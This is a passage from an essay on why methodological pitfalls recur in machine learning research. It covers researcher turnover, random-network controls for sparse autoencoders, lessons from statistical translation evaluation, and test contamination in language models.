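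Turnover of researchers may be a second reason that old pitfalls are found again. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. Deep learning took over the field after 2012, when the image network AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin. Bao and Li measured how similar each researcher's papers were each year to that researcher's earlier ones. After 2012, a similarity 10 points higher on a 100-point scale was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower, although researchers who stuck to their topics published more papers.

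So researchers had some incentive to leave old topics behind, and perhaps the warnings that went with them. But the effect is small. After Bao and Li allowed for differences between authors and years, their full statistical model accounted for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. They did not study whether anyone forgot a check. Citation impact also rose most for people whose new papers overlapped with their old ones by 25% to 50%, and these people are well placed to carry old checks into a new field.

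The third reason is that old checks often need redesigning before they work. Control tasks, for instance, do not extend easily from words to whole sentences. A common score for autoencoders measures how much of a model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, but a random model has no predictive ability to preserve. Results also depend on how the random weights are chosen. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, models with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more than models at initialisation did, so two careful researchers could both run an untrained control and reach different conclusions. Chanin could not use artificial data to check two of his six evaluations, because those two need real text or a real language model.

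The evidence is best for this third reason, since the obstacles are visible in the experiments. But it better explains why researchers ran a control late than why they didn't run one at all. Anyone who had trained an autoencoder on a trained Pythia model could have immediately trained another on a randomly initialized one.

### Lessons from statistical translation

Saphra and colleagues (2023) argued that the age of large language models was repeating the age of statistical translation that Franz Och's 2005 keynote opened. They compared how the whole field works more than any single method. Large companies dominated translation into English for years because they had the most data and computers, but in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the annual competition, helped by an efficient software library, KenLM. They concluded that differences in scale are temporary and that researchers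 without big budgets should keep working on the same problems.

Some old problems in evaluation have returned with newer models. By 2005 researchers had noticed that BLEU, which counts matching phrases, might favour translation systems built from phrases. Scoring an autoencoder by its reconstruction introduces a similar bias, since autoencoders are trained to reconstruct. Human judgements had problems too. By 2011 researchers had found that people's choices between pairs of translations often gave no consistent order, so a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 2022 OpenAI was asking raters to rank its chat models' answers from best to worst, and Saphra and colleagues warn that the same inconsistency makes these rankings a noisy signal.

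Progress on an approach can stop abruptly. Neural networks displaced statistical translation within about two years, and Google switched in 2016. Most of the ideas academics had developed for the older systems, including detailed models of syntax, fell out of use, while some neglected ideas about neural networks became central.

Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on their experience and their reading of the field's history, and that "history does not always repeat". They also acknowledge that the gap between companies and universities closed only because many people worked on it. By their own figures, the computing power used for large language models was doubling in less than a year, much faster than hardware improves. This weakens the comparison, since waiting for cheaper computers may not work this time. The parallels about evaluation are more convincing because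 they depend on how people judge language, which doesn't change when the models do.

### Lessons that travelled and pitfalls that were new

Some warnings did carry over to the new models. Vig and colleagues included an untrained GPT-2 in their 2020 study, only two years after the first studies of random encoders. One of those colleagues, Yonatan Belinkov, also wrote the survey of probing. The objection that rescaling a network changes its sharpness reached transformers together with a remedy, adaptive sharpness. Developers who compress language models with second derivatives still use and cite the pruning formula of 1993.

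Some researchers did run the untrained-network control on sparse autoencoders. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that auto-interpretability scores differed between the two. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw the gap between trained and random networks shrink as language models grew. A control run only once, on a small model, can therefore give false reassurance about a large one.

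Other pitfalls had no close precedent in the older models. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching one layer can send a token to a different expert in the next, a problem that plain recurrent networks didn't have. Contamination is an older problem, but it has grown because language models learn from so much of the web that their training text may include the questions of a later test. Saphra and colleagues cite apparent gains in writing code and in reasoning about other people's beliefs that came from such exposure.

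Counting repeated mistakes also exaggerates how often they happen, because researchers who remember an old warning and run the check usually mention it in a sentence, if at all. When researchers miss the warning, someone else may write a whole paper about the mistake.
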